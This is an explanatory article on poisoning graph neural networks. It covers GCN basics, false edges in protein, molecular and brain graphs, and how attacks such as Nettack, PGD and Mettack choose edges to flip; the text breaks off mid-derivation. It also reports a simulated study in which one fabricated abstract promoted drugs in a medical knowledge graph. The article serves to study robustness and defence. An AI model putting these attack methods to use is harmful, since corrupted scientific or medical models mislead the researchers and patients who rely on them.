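# Data poisoning of graph neural networks, and defences that down-weight uncertain parts of the graph

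## What does it mean to poison a graph neural network?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that learns from a graph, which is a set of things (nodes) and the connections between them (edges). Chemists use GNNs to predict the properties of molecules, and biologists can apply them to networks of interacting proteins. Computer scientists have mostly tested them on citation networks, where the nodes are papers and the edges are citations. Poisoning a GNN means corrupting its training data before the model learns from it, usually by adding false edges or deleting real ones. The trained model then makes wrong predictions, sometimes about nodes whose own records nobody changed.

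False edges in a graph can come from a faulty experiment as well as from a malicious attacker. Most research assumes an attacker who looks for the most damaging edges available. This assumption is useful even to someone who worries only about faulty experiments, because fifty accidental changes can do no more damage than fifty changes chosen by a perfect attacker.

### Nodes, edges, features and labels

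Cora, for example, is a network of 2,708 research papers. Its adjacency matrix $A$ has one row and one column per paper, with $A_{ij}=1$ if a citation links papers $i$ and $j$ and 0 otherwise. Researchers normally ignore which of the two papers cited the other, so $A$ is symmetric. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per paper and one column for each of 1,433 words, and records which of those words each paper contains. Each paper is also labelled with one of seven topics.

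A molecule fits the same scheme, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2017) uses QM9, a collection of about 134,000 small organic molecules. Each row of $X$ describes an atom, and the edges also carry information, such as the type of bond or the distance between two atoms. The label belongs to the whole molecule and might be the energy needed to break it apart.

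### Message passing and the graph convolutional network

Gilmer and colleagues showed that at least eight earlier models were versions of one procedure, which they called message passing. Every node $v$ starts with a vector $h_v$, its features. In each round it collects a message from every neighbour, adds the messages up and updates its vector:

$$h_v^{\text{new}}=U\Big(h_v,\ \sum_{u\in N(v)} M(h_v,h_u,e_{uv})\Big)$$

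Here $N(v)$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours and $e_{uv}$ describes the edge between $u$ and $v$. The model learns the message function $M$ and the update function $U$, which may differ from round to round. After two rounds a node's vector depends on everything within two steps of it.

The standard model is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced. It handles all nodes at once:

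$$H^{(l+1)}=\sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}H^{(l)}W^{(l)}\right)$$

$H^{(l)}$ holds every node's current vector and starts as $X$. $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of learned weights that recombines the entries of each vector. $\tilde A$ is the adjacency matrix with an extra edge from each node to itself, and $\tilde D$ holds the number of neighbours $d_i$ of each node $i$, counting itself. Together, $\tilde A$ and $\tilde D$ replace each node's vector with a weighted sum over its neighbourhood, in which neighbour $j$ of node $i$ gets the weight $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$. The function $\sigma$ is non-linear and typically sets negative numbers to zero. Kipf and Welling used two such layers, and the second ends by turning each node's scores into class probabilities.

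A GCN learns only $W$. The graph alone determines the averaging weights, so the model treats a false citation the same as a genuine one. With two layers, a false edge changes the predictions for the two nodes it connects and for their neighbours. An attacker can therefore change what the model predicts for a node without altering that node's features or any of its edges, as Zügner and Günnemann (2019) concluded in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*.

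Averaging over neighbours helps because papers mostly cite papers on their own topic. This tendency of connected nodes to share a label is called homophily, and where it holds, a paper's neighbours are extra evidence about its topic. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports an accuracy of 0.53 for a one-layer network that ignores the edges and 0.71 for a one-layer GCN, which adds one averaging step.

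### How few false edges it takes

Suppose each paper carries a single score, +1 if its words point to the correct topic and −1 if they point to a wrong one, and replace the GCN's weights with a plain average. A paper with two true neighbours averages three scores of +1, its own included. Now give it $m$ false neighbours that each score −1:

$$\text{average}=\frac{3-m}{3+m}$$

One false edge lowers the average from 1 to 0.5. Two lower it to 0.2, three to zero, and four to −1/7, which flips the prediction. A paper with 20 true neighbours starts with 21 positive scores, so flipping its prediction takes 22 false edges. Most papers are closer to the first example. Cora has about four links per paper, and the prediction for a paper with four true neighbours flips at the sixth false edge.

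Real attacks on single nodes roughly follow this pattern. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) found in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* that the number of changes needed to misclassify a chosen node is usually proportional to its number of neighbours. The GCN's actual weights give the attacker some help that the plain average doesn't show. Since the weight is $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, a false neighbour with a count of 3 weighs twice as much as a true one with a count of 12, so the attacker gains more by linking the target to papers with few connections.

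But the example holds every score fixed while the edges change, which leaves out a bigger effect of poisoning. The model learns its weights from the false edges, so the scores themselves become wrong.

### Why poisoning is the natural threat here

Node classification usually includes the test nodes in training and hides only their labels, whereas most machine learning keeps test examples out of training entirely. Kipf and Welling trained on 20 labelled papers per topic, which in Cora makes 140 of 2,708 papers, but the model also had access to the words and citations of every paper, including those in the test set. Learning from a few labelled and many unlabelled examples is called semi-supervised learning. The setting is transductive when the unlabelled examples are the ones the model must classify. In an inductive setting, new nodes arrive after training.

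In the transductive setting, the defender has only one graph and must use it as it is, so if it contains false edges, the model trains on them. In an evasion attack, by contrast, the model trains on a clean graph and the attacker changes the data the model is given afterwards. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) showed that this setup is odd when the test nodes were already in the training graph, because the defender can save the clean graph and swap it back in before making predictions. This defence is perfect and loses no accuracy, but the model learns nothing about robustness. The same problem appeared in the paper's experiment on Cora, where a flexible GNN trained against simulated attacks, with labels guessed from the clean graph, reached almost perfect robustness by memorising which features went with which guessed label.

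The trick fails against poisoning because the defender never had a clean copy of the graph. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore pair evasion with inductive learning and poisoning with transductive learning. The survey *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* (2018) describes most of the attacks it covers as poisoning attacks, with node classification done transductively. Evasion remains a concern for graphs that keep growing, as citation networks do in practice.

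A graph neural network can also classify whole graphs. For molecules, Gilmer and colleagues add a final step, the readout, which combines the final vectors of all the atoms into one prediction $\hat y=R(\{h_v\})$. The training set then consists of many molecules with no edges between them, so a false bond in one can affect the prediction for another only through the learned weights, to which thousands of other molecules also contribute. The molecules of interest typically turn up after training, so it makes sense to study evasion. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020) noted in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* that most attacks and defences concern single nodes, so most of the evidence comes from the setting with one large graph.

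### Two problems, one inside the other

The usual formal statement of poisoning has two levels:

$$\max_{\tilde A\in\Phi(A)} \mathcal L_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\tilde A,X),y\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta \mathcal L_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(\tilde A,X),y\big)$$

The right-hand part of the formula describes ordinary training, in which the defender receives a graph $\tilde A$ and finds the weights $\theta^*$ that best fit the known labels. In the left-hand part, the attacker chooses $\tilde A$ from $\Phi(A)$, the set of graphs he can produce, to maximise the trained model's error. The formula for an evasion attack is the same except that $\theta^*$ comes from training on the clean $A$.

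Poisoning is hard because attackers must change the graph before the model is trained. To judge a candidate graph exactly, they would have to train a model on it, and there are a great many candidates. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of papers that an attacker could link or unlink, which gives about 6.7 trillion ways to make just two changes. Attackers therefore approximate, usually using a stand-in model that they train themselves.

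One experiment shows how much the inner level matters. Zügner and Günnemann poisoned Cora-ML, a relative of Cora, by changing 25% of its edges, then tested weights trained on one version of the graph against the other. Weights trained on the clean graph scored 0.85 on that graph and 0.83 on the poisoned one, while weights trained on the poisoned graph scored only 0.52 on the clean one. The changed edges did nearly all their damage during training, and restoring the original edges afterwards would not have repaired the model without retraining. This does not mean that GCNs resist evasion in general, since Zügner and Günnemann chose those edges to spoil the training.

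$\Phi(A)$ enforces the budget, the largest number of changes the attacker may make. Papers normally express it as a share of the edges. Gosch and colleagues pointed out that even 5% is large relative to a single node's neighbourhood. On Cora-ML they put 5% at 798 changes, while the average node has 5.68 neighbours. The 798 seems to count every edge in both directions; by Zügner and Günnemann's count of 7,981 edges, 5% would be about 400. With either count, the attacker can replace a node's entire neighbourhood many times over and stay within budget. Some papers therefore add a limit per node, and Zügner and Günnemann also required that no node lose its last edge and that the distribution of neighbour counts barely change.

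### What the attacker wants, knows and can touch

A global attack aims to lower accuracy over all the test nodes, while a targeted attack aims to make the model misclassify particular ones. The budget for a targeted attack often depends on how many neighbours the target has. In Mujkanovic and colleagues' experiments, an attacker with a 70% budget may make seven changes against a node with ten neighbours. Targeted attacks can directly alter the target's own edges or features, or they can work through other nodes.

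Jin and colleagues sort attackers by knowledge into three groups:

- A white-box attacker knows everything, including the model's parameters, the graph and the labels.
- A grey-box attacker has the graph and the training labels but not the parameters, and builds a stand-in model from what he has.
- A black-box attacker has neither parameters nor labels. He knows the graph and the features and may query the model for its outputs.

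The middle case is the usual one for poisoning, and it is plausible for citation data. Ma, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, observe that citations, paper contents and topics are all public, while the model may be intellectual property. They give their attacker the entire graph because partial knowledge tends to weaken attacks and they wanted strong ones. White-box attacks are less realistic but more informative, since a defence that withstands an attacker who knows everything should be less vulnerable to one who knows less.

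Then there is the question of what he can change. Edges get most of the attention, here as in the literature. The alternatives are:

- **Features.** Ma and colleagues, whose nodes carry text, altered it at the level of characters, words and whole sentences.
- **Labels.** Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, give the attacker two separate budgets, one for flipped labels and one for inserted or deleted edges, so that moving an edge costs two. Label attacks leave a different trail. According to *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026), the established ones do not alter homophily much, so a defence that hunts for links between dissimilar papers would find little to remove.
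- **Injected nodes.** The attacker adds fake nodes and links them to real ones. Changing what is already in the graph requires permission to edit it, an objection that *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) raises against edge attacks. An author can put any citation he likes into a new paper of his own, but he can't put one into somebody else's.

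### The citation networks, and the floor

Three citation networks recur throughout this literature. The sizes and accuracies below come from Kipf and Welling. The feature-only model is an ordinary neural network (a multilayer perceptron) that classifies each paper from its words, without using citations.

| | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,708 | 3,327 | 19,717 |
| Citation links | 5,429 | 4,732 | 44,338 |
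| Word features | 1,433 | 3,703 | 500 |
| Topics | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Papers with a training label | 5.2% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| Feature-only accuracy | 55.1% | 46.5% | 71.4% |
| GCN accuracy | 81.5% | 70.3% | 79.0% |

Other papers give slightly different figures for datasets with the same names. *Uncertainty-Matching Graph Neural Networks to Defend Against Poisoning Attacks* (Shanthamallu, Thiagarajan and Spanias, 2020) lists 5,278 edges for Cora and 4,614 for Citeseer, and Zügner and Günnemann used a version of Citeseer with only 2,110 papers. Cora-ML, which has 2,810 papers, is a separate dataset from Cora. Accuracies reported under the same dataset name are therefore not always comparable across papers.

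The row for the feature-only model matters most for judging defences. Edge poisoning cannot affect a model that uses no edges, whatever the attacker's budget, so anyone can match this model's accuracy by ignoring the citations. In Kipf and Welling's set-up, a defended GNN that drops below 55.1% on Cora is therefore worse than using no graph at all. On Citeseer, Zügner and Günnemann needed to change only 5% of the edges, fewer than 200, to push a GCN below a feature-only baseline. Mujkanovic and colleagues use the same baseline in their measure of robustness to global attacks, which counts only accuracy above the feature-only line and stops counting once an attack has pushed the model down to that line.

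The floor also shows how much accuracy a defence has to protect. The citations add 26 points of accuracy on Cora and 24 on Citeseer, but fewer than 8 on Pubmed. A defence that loses 8 points on the clean Pubmed graph therefore does worse there than a model that ignores the citations.

The feature-only model's accuracy is a floor only if the attacker changes nothing but edges. An attacker who flips labels or rewrites the text harms that model too. The floor also varies with the data. Zügner and Günnemann attacked PolBlogs too, a network of 1,222 political blogs in two classes with no node features, where a feature-only model could do no better than guess.

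## How do false connections enter biological, chemical and brain graphs?

Edges in biological, chemical and brain graphs are harder to check than citations, which can be looked up in a paper's reference list, because most of them stand for things nobody can see directly. These edges can be wrong for three reasons. An experiment can report a connection that isn't there or miss one that is (measurement error). A person or program can then enter a finding into a database incorrectly (curation error). Someone can also plant a false record deliberately (poisoning).

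Researchers have documented measurement errors in protein and brain graphs, and curation errors in protein databases and in graphs that software extracts from medical texts. All the deliberate poisoning described below took place in simulations.

### Proteins: what the experiments get wrong

Biologists often use the yeast two-hybrid assay to test whether two proteins bind. They attach the proteins to separate halves of a molecular switch inside a yeast cell, and if the proteins bind, the halves meet and turn on a reporter gene. *Protein–Protein Interactions More Conserved within Species than across Species* (2006) reports that two proteins sometimes turn the gene on without binding, and cites two research groups that each put the false-positive rate at about 50%. That figure must be the share of reported pairs that don't bind, because if half of all the non-binding pairs in yeast tested positive,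 a screen would report millions of interactions.

A newer version of the assay does much better. Lambourne, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental assessment of AI-based interactome mapping*, tested it on 108 pairs of yeast proteins from a positive reference set and 198 random pairs. It detected 22% of the reference pairs and none of the random ones. But a test on 198 random pairs would usually miss a false-positive rate as low as 0.1%, and even that rate would matter. Yeast has about 5,900 protein-coding genes, which make about 17 million pairs, so it would add about 17,000 false interactions to a network that probably has between 20,000 and 40,000 real ones. Lambourne and colleagues therefore had good reason to repeat their tests. A pair entered their map only after it had passed two more, and they then checked the whole map with two different assays.

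The resulting map has 1,880 interactions between different proteins, which is only 5% to 9% of the estimated total. *Yeast Two-Hybrid, a Powerful Tool for Systems Biology* explains that the assay misses real interactions because proteins embedded in membranes mostly escape the classic version, the attached switch can interfere with binding, and yeast may lack the chemical modifications that proteins from higher organisms need. A large screen also misses pairs by chance. *Effector–host interactome map links type III secretion systems in healthy gut microbiomes*, which maps how proteins from gut bacteria bind to human ones, used repeat screens to estimate that its main screen found about 32% of the interactions the assay could detect. If an assay can detect 22% of real interactions and a screen finds 32% of those, it finds 7% of the total. The two figures come from different projects, but their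 product is within the 5% to 9% range that Lambourne and colleagues found.

False-negative rates also depend on what counts as a negative, so rates from different papers are hard to compare. The result of a two-hybrid test can change when the two proteins swap halves of the switch. *Protein Complex Evolution Does Not Involve Extensive Network Rewiring* reports that the false-negative rate of one early yeast screen fell sharply, to 0.10, when an interaction counted as a negative only if both arrangements had failed.

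Two screens of the same organism often have few pairs in common, and it is tempting to conclude that most of their findings are false. Huang, Jedynak and Bader (2007), in *Where Have All the Interactions Gone?*, pointed out that missed interactions can produce the same result. Suppose a fraction $f$ of each screen's pairs is false, and each screen independently finds a fraction $s$ of the real interactions. Then the share of one screen's pairs that the other confirms is roughly

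$$\text{overlap}\approx(1-f)\,s$$

An overlap of 22% could mean that each screen found 22% of the real interactions and reported no false ones, or that each found 44% and half of its list is false. Huang and colleagues adapted capture–recapture statistics, which are used to count wildlife, to estimate the rates of false and missed interactions together.

### Proteins: what the databases add

Lambourne and colleagues report that public databases list about 200,000 pairs of yeast proteins as interacting, at least five times the estimated number of real interactions. About 83% of the pairs come from methods related to affinity purification, in which researchers pull one protein out of the cell and identify whatever comes with it. Proteins in the same complex come out together whether or not they touch. If they don't touch, the original finding is still correct, but an edge that is supposed to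 mean "these two proteins bind" is false. Most of the excess probably comes from such pairs rather than from failed experiments. When Lambourne and colleagues retested samples from the major datasets, the datasets that supply most of the published pairs scored closer to random pairs than to known interactions.

Interaction lists that curators compile from published papers also contain false edges. *New insights into protein-protein interaction data lead to increased estimates* reports a recheck of 100 curated yeast interactions. The reviewers had no confidence in 35 of them, considered only 25 substantiated, and placed the other 40 in between. Well-studied proteins appeared about equally often in the false interactions (21.4%) and the true ones (22%). This suggests that the errors don't cluster on well-studied proteins, although a sample of 60 could reveal only a large difference. Missing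 edges do cluster, because the well-supported interactions in the literature concentrate around a few heavily studied proteins, as Lambourne and colleagues found. A protein with few edges may therefore just have been studied less.

Anyone who trains a graph neural network on human proteins must choose a database of protein interactions. *EssSubgraph improves performance and generalizability of mammalian essential gene prediction* (Wen, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025) compared seven, keeping only high-confidence interactions. The network from PCNet had about eleven times as many edges as the one from STRING (2,724,724 against 244,978), but only about one and a half times as many genes (19,781 against 13,137). Some of this difference arises because the databases count different things as interactions, and several include links that aren't physical.

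### What bad protein edges do to a trained model

Even errors on this scale barely affect some GNNs trained on protein networks. In *Informed, but Not Always Improved*, Coşkun, Siegl and colleagues (2025) retrained two published GNNs that classify tumours into subtypes. The nodes are mostly genes, and the edges come from interaction databases. Each patient is a separate example, with the same edges but different measurements at the nodes. Coşkun and colleagues deleted random edges in steps until none remained, and accuracy fell by at most 1.4%.

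This is a poor kind of robustness, because the models gained little from the graph. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method that used only the patients' measurements, outperformed both of them. Adding edges did more harm when Coşkun and colleagues removed the branch of one model that processes the measurements without the graph. After they added false edges equal to 160% of the original number, that model's accuracy fell to nearly the level of guessing.

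The results differ when the model classifies the genes themselves, as models classify papers in Cora. Coşkun and colleagues recount an experiment on EMOGI, a GNN that identifies cancer genes. Its developers repeatedly swapped the endpoints of two edges, which made the connections false but left every gene with the same number of neighbours. EMOGI's performance declined substantially, so it did depend on which genes were connected to each other. Wen and colleagues, who predict which genes a cell can't live without, also perturbed their network and found that their model's performance was more stable than the alternatives'.

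A protein model therefore needs the same feature-only baseline as a citation model before anyone credits it with resisting false edges.

### Graphs that software reads out of papers

Some biomedical graphs come from experiments. Others come from software that extracts edges such as "drug A treats disease B" from sentences in medical papers. The result is a knowledge graph, in which each edge has a named relation.

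The extraction software also makes mistakes. Kabal, Harzallah and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Graph Self-Supervised Learning to Real-World Noise*, give examples from a graph they extracted from biomedical texts. "Avian influenza and Ebola virus hemorrhagic fever" became one node, and a sentence about patients' ages produced an edge from "median age" to "63 year". They ran the same test on this graph and on one that experts had curated. GNNs learned a vector for each node without labels, and Kabal and colleagues used the vectors to sort 1,040 medical terms into eight types. Guessing would score 12.5%, and vectors from a language model, which ignore the graph, scored 46%.

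| What the GNN learned to reconstruct | Curated graph | Extracted graph |
|---|---|---|
| The relations between nodes | 55.8% | 30.4% |
| The nodes' own text features (best model) | 54.8% | 53.6% |

The model that learned from relations lost 25 points, leaving it well below the score achieved without the graph. Adding inferred links to the extracted graph, removing suspicious ones, or doing both raised its score only to about 40%. The model that learned from text features was almost unaffected, because its training objective is to preserve the language model's vectors regardless of a node's neighbours.

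False edges can't account for the whole 25-point drop. The average node has 13.6 neighbours in the curated graph and 1.85 in the extracted one, which is also broken into 6,987 separate pieces. The curated graph follows rules about which types of thing each relation may connect, and those rules almost reveal the answer to a test about types. The experiment measures the overall effect of replacing a good graph with a bad one, and a large part of that effect may come from what the extracted graph lacks.

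Someone could also plant a false claim for the software to find. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, using a graph of 59,927 drugs, diseases and genes extracted from 3.8 million papers. To look for new treatments, people train a model on such a graph to rank every drug by its relevance to a disease. Yang and colleagues first added a single false link between a drug and a disease to raise that drug's ranking. Before the change, 0.3% of the promoted drugs ranked first for their disease and 1.9% ranked in the top ten. Afterwards, 48.2% ranked first and 64.3% ranked in the top ten.

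An outsider can't normally edit the graph, but a false paper can change it. In one test, adding a single fabricated abstract to millions of real ones moved 71.3% of drug–disease pairs from the top 1,000 into the top ten.

One paper in 3.8 million can matter this much because the models in this experiment give each drug its own vector and fit that vector to the drug's links, which may be very few for an obscure drug. Yang and colleagues found that rare and new drugs were easier to promote, and that a model that shares more of its parameters between nodes was less affected by the false link. None of these models was a GNN, so the percentages don't carry over to one, but a GNN trained on the same graph would receive the same false edge.

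A graph built from preprints was easier to poison than a graph of the same size built from peer-reviewed articles. A strict filter for suspicious links weakened the attack, but it also removed many real links and made the rankings worse.

*A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) describes a related weakness in graphs that language models consult to answer questions. Changing 60 of the 134,072 words in the documents used to build the graph reduced answer accuracy from 95% to 50%. The experiment used the graph for lookup rather than training, so it shows how easily text can corrupt a graph but not how much the corruption would harm a GNN trained on it.

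### Molecules: the bonds are usually right

A chemist who adds a molecule to a database usually knows its structure, because she made it or confirmed it with instruments. Bonds also follow rules. For example, carbon normally forms four bonds, so software can reject a record in which a false bond gives it five. Citation graphs have no comparable limit on how many papers a paper can cite. Chemical databases do contain some wrong structures, such as a molecule confused with its mirror image, but the labels are usually less reliable than the structures.

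Many labels come from assays, laboratory tests of whether a compound has an effect such as blocking a protein or poisoning a cell. The results vary between laboratories, and a small variation can change the label of a compound near the cut-off between "active" and "inactive". Some errors follow a pattern. For example, certain compounds look active in many unrelated tests because they fluoresce or clump together.

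The pattern matters more than the number of errors. Suppose a fraction $\rho$ of all labels flips at random, and a fraction $\eta$ of some family of similar molecules is really active. The fraction labelled active is then

$$\eta_{\text{observed}}=(1-\rho)\,\eta+\rho\,(1-\eta)$$

With 10% of labels wrong, a family that is 90% active appears 82% active, and a model trained on enough of these molecules still learns that the family is active. But if the 1,000 wrong labels in a set of 10,000 molecules are all in one family of 1,000, the model learns the opposite of the truth about that family, while its accuracy on everything else stays high.

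An attacker who can contribute to a public dataset could submit real molecules with invented results. Every bond would be correct, so a search for false edges would find nothing.

Work on attacks against molecular GNNs gives only indirect evidence about this. Ennadir, Abbahaddou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Graph Classification Robustness with Singular Pooling*, use the example of an edited bond type that leads a model to misjudge a drug. They study evasion, where the molecule is changed after the model has trained on clean data. Their theory bounds the average damage over all small changes to a molecule, so it describes accidents better than attacks. They expect this bound to offer some insight into the worst case as well, but the average can be low even if a few changes, the ones an attacker would look for, are very harmful. Evasion results also can't show how much accuracy a GNN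 loses when it trains on mislabelled molecules.

### Brains: wrong nodes, wrong bundles and arbitrary thresholds

Connectomics is the mapping of connections in the brain. At the finest scale, researchers cut brain tissue into very thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope and use software to trace each neuron from slice to slice. The software makes a split error when it loses track of a neuron and records it as two, and a merge error when it records two neurons as one.

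Merges and splits are mistakes about nodes in the graph, and each one changes many edges at once. If the software merges two neurons that have 100 partners each and none in common, the resulting node has 200 partners, half of them false for either neuron. A split removes a branch from its neuron, along with all the connections on that branch. People therefore proofread the software's output, which is slow work.

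In living people, researchers trace nerve fibres with diffusion tractography, which uses magnetic resonance imaging to follow the direction in which water moves through the brain. Water moves more easily along fibres than across them. Each measurement covers a volume that holds a huge number of fibres, and fibres that cross can look the same as fibres that touch and turn away. In an international challenge led by Klaus Maier-Hein and published in 2017, 20 research groups traced the fibres of a simulated brain whose true fibre bundles the organisers knew. Most methods found at least part of about 90% of the real bundles, but they also produced more invalid bundles than valid ones. Half of the invalid bundles appeared consistently across groups, so keeping only the connections on which several methods agree would leave many false ones.

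In a functional connectivity graph, an edge means that activity in two brain regions rises and falls together, not that the regions are physically connected. The graph therefore depends heavily on how researchers process the scan. Pakravan (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning*, names head motion, differences between scanners, the choice of brain atlas and arbitrary thresholds among the sources of error.

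The case study in that paper shows how a threshold can create edges. Pakravan trained a GNN to distinguish 74 people with cocaine use disorder from 64 people without it. Each scan covers 48 brain regions and consists of three windows of 100 time points. For each window, Pakravan computed the partial correlation between every two regions, which is the correlation that remains after allowing for the other 46, then ignored its sign and kept the strongest quarter. There are 1,128 pairs of regions, so every window of every scan ends up with about 282 edges. With so few time points, chance alone produces partial correlations with a standard deviation of about

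$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{100-46-3}}\approx 0.14$$

This assumes that the time points are independent, but successive moments of a brain scan aren't, so the real figure is higher. The graph of a brain with no connections would still have 282 edges, all produced by noise.

The GNN classified 80.0% of people correctly, compared with 54% for always guessing the larger group, so the graphs contain some real information. But the 80% applies to graphs built in this one way, and we can't tell from it how many of the remaining errors come from false edges. The tractography figures are similarly limited because they are counts of invalid bundles, not measurements of how those bundles affect a trained classifier.

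### Why the same number of errors can do different amounts of harm

Take a graph with as many nodes as Cora, 2,708, and suppose for simplicity that each paper has two true neighbours. In the plain-average example, it takes four false neighbours to flip the prediction for such a paper. Fifty random false edges have 100 ends, so the average paper receives $\lambda=100/2708\approx0.037$ of them. The number of papers that receive four or more is, on average, about

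$$2708\times\frac{\lambda^4}{24}\approx 0.0002$$

The fifty errors will almost certainly not change any of the model's predictions. An attacker with the same number of edges can add four to each of twelve chosen papers and change the predictions for all twelve. An attacker who also accounts for how the false edges will affect training can do even more damage.

Systematic errors in scientific data lie somewhere between these two cases. Nobody chose them to do damage, but they accumulate in the same places. Coşkun and colleagues tested this with an artificial graph designed to be useful. It had two clusters of 16 nodes, with every node connected to all the others in its cluster and to none in the other, which makes 240 edges. They damaged the graph in several ways and trained a GCN on each damaged version.

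| Damage to the graph | Effect on the GCN |
|---|---|
| Random edges deleted | Stable up to 30%; worse than using no graph at 70% |
| Random false edges added | Stable up to 40% extra; reduced to guessing from 80% |
| Selected nodes stripped of all their edges | Worse than using no graph after 2 nodes |
| Selected nodes moved to the wrong cluster | Worse than using no graph after 3 nodes |

Stripping two nodes removes at most 58 edges, even if "two nodes" means two in each cluster. Random deletion had to remove about 168 edges to do comparable harm. After random deletion, a node usually keeps some neighbours and can still receive information through them, whereas a stripped node is cut off completely. Split and merge errors in electron microscopy, and the case of a protein that nobody has studied, are more like the last two rows of the table than the first two.

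Random error does serious damage once there is enough of it. With 80% extra edges, the average node in this graph has 12 false neighbours alongside its 15 true ones, and averaging over them makes the two clusters nearly indistinguishable. Accuracy began to drop sharply at about 50% extra edges, and by 80% every training run ended near the level of guessing. But accuracy declined gradually as Coşkun and colleagues moved more nodes to the wrong cluster. They suggest that the moved nodes spoiled only the cluster they joined, so the model could still learn from the other one.

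## How do attackers choose which edges to change, and how much harm do they do?

An attacker who changes edges at random needs no knowledge of the labels or the model, but a few dozen such changes do almost no damage. More effective attacks use more information. The simplest uses only the labels, most use a trained stand-in model, and the most elaborate, Mettack, also uses how that model learns.

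### DICE: a rule based on labels

DICE stands for "delete internally, connect externally". For each change, the attacker picks at random, with equal probability, between deleting an edge that joins two nodes of the same class and adding an edge between two nodes of different classes. Both changes lower homophily, so a node's neighbours become worse evidence about its label.

Zügner and Günnemann tried DICE on Cora-ML and gave it every paper's true label, including those in the test set, which a real attacker wouldn't have. Changing 1% of the edges had no effect on a GCN's error rate. Changing 10%, or about 798 edges, raised it from 16.6% to 19.5%. DICE wastes most of its changes because it treats all pairs of papers from different classes alike, although a false link to a paper with two citations matters much more than one to a paper with fifty.

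### FGA, Nettack and PGD: attacks on a stand-in model

An attacker with a stand-in model can estimate the effect of each change before making it. He trains a GCN on the public data, pretends that each entry of the adjacency matrix $A$ can vary continuously, and computes how fast the loss rises as that entry grows:

$$g_{uv}=\frac{\partial \mathcal L_{\text{attack}}}{\partial A_{uv}}\qquad\qquad s_{uv}=g_{uv}\,(1-2A_{uv})$$

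The gradient $g_{uv}$ describes the effect of adding an edge. An existing edge can only be deleted, so the score $s_{uv}$ reverses the gradient's sign where $A_{uv}=1$. If a missing edge has a gradient of 0.3 and an existing edge has one of −0.5, their scores are 0.3 and 0.5, so deleting the existing edge looks more damaging.

The fast gradient attack (FGA) flips the pair with the best score for the chosen target, recomputes the gradients and repeats until the budget runs out. It is fast but approximate, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change and an edge can only jump between 0 and 1.

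Nettack avoids this approximation by simplifying the stand-in model. It removes the non-linear function from a two-layer GCN, which leaves the class scores

$$Z=\hat A^2XW$$

where $\hat A$ is the GCN's matrix of averaging weights. The attacker can now quickly work out what the target's scores would be after each possible change. He looks at the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If the margin is 0.3 now, and one false edge would lower it to 0.1 while another would lower it to −0.2, he picks the second, and the stand-in misclassifies the target. Nettack is greedy, meaning that it makes the best single change, then the next best, and never takes one back. It can also change features, and it rejects edges that would noticeably alter the graph's distribution of neighbour counts.

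A greedy attack can miss two edges that do little separately but a lot together. Projected gradient descent (PGD) considers all the changes at once. It gives every pair a value $S_{uv}$ between 0 and 1, which describes how far the attacker has flipped it:

$$A'=A+(1-2A)\odot S,\qquad \sum_{u<v}S_{uv}\le\Delta$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\Delta$ is the budget. The attacker starts with small values, moves them all in the direction that raises the loss, and shrinks them whenever their sum exceeds the budget. A pair that gains value early can lose it later. Because each edge in the real graph must be either present or absent, the attacker finally treats each $S_{uv}$ as a probability, draws several graphs at random, and keeps the most damaging one that fits the budget.

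PGD is slow because it has to handle every pair of nodes, and Pubmed has about 194 million pairs. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) measured how long it took to attack 50 Pubmed papers by changing one edge for each. PGD took 69 minutes, while PR-BCD, a variant that works on a random block of pairs at a time, took three.

In the basic form of these attacks, the attacker keeps the stand-in model's weights fixed while choosing which edges to change. The attacker can still use those changes for poisoning, but the choice doesn't account for how training on the changed graph would alter the weights.

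### Mettack: differentiating through training

Zügner and Günnemann designed Mettack to account for training as well. It is a global, grey-box attack, which proceeds as follows:

1. Train a stand-in model on the labelled nodes, and use its predictions as guessed labels for all the others.
2. Reset the stand-in to random weights $\theta_0$ and train it for $T$ steps on the current graph, recording the weights after each step.
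3. Compute the trained model's loss on the guessed labels. Differentiate that loss with respect to every entry of $A$, back through all $T$ steps of training.
4. Flip the pair with the highest score $s_{uv}$ that the attack's limits on neighbour counts allow.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new graph, and stop when the budget runs out.

The attacker needs the guessed labels because he wants to cause errors on test nodes, whose true labels he doesn't have. The stand-in model is the same simplified GCN that Nettack uses, except that it still outputs class probabilities.

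Step 3 is the new part. Changing an edge affects the final loss in two ways:

$$\frac{d\mathcal L_{\text{attack}}}{dA_{uv}}=\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{attack}}}{\partial A_{uv}}+\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{attack}}}{\partial\theta_T}\cdot\frac{d\theta_T}{dA_{uv}}$$

The first term is the direct effect, in which the edge changes the neighbourhoods that the finished model averages over. FGA uses only this term. The second is the effect on the weights $\theta_T$ that the model ends up with. To find it, the attacker follows the weights through training. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of $\alpha$, each step changes their dependence on the graph by

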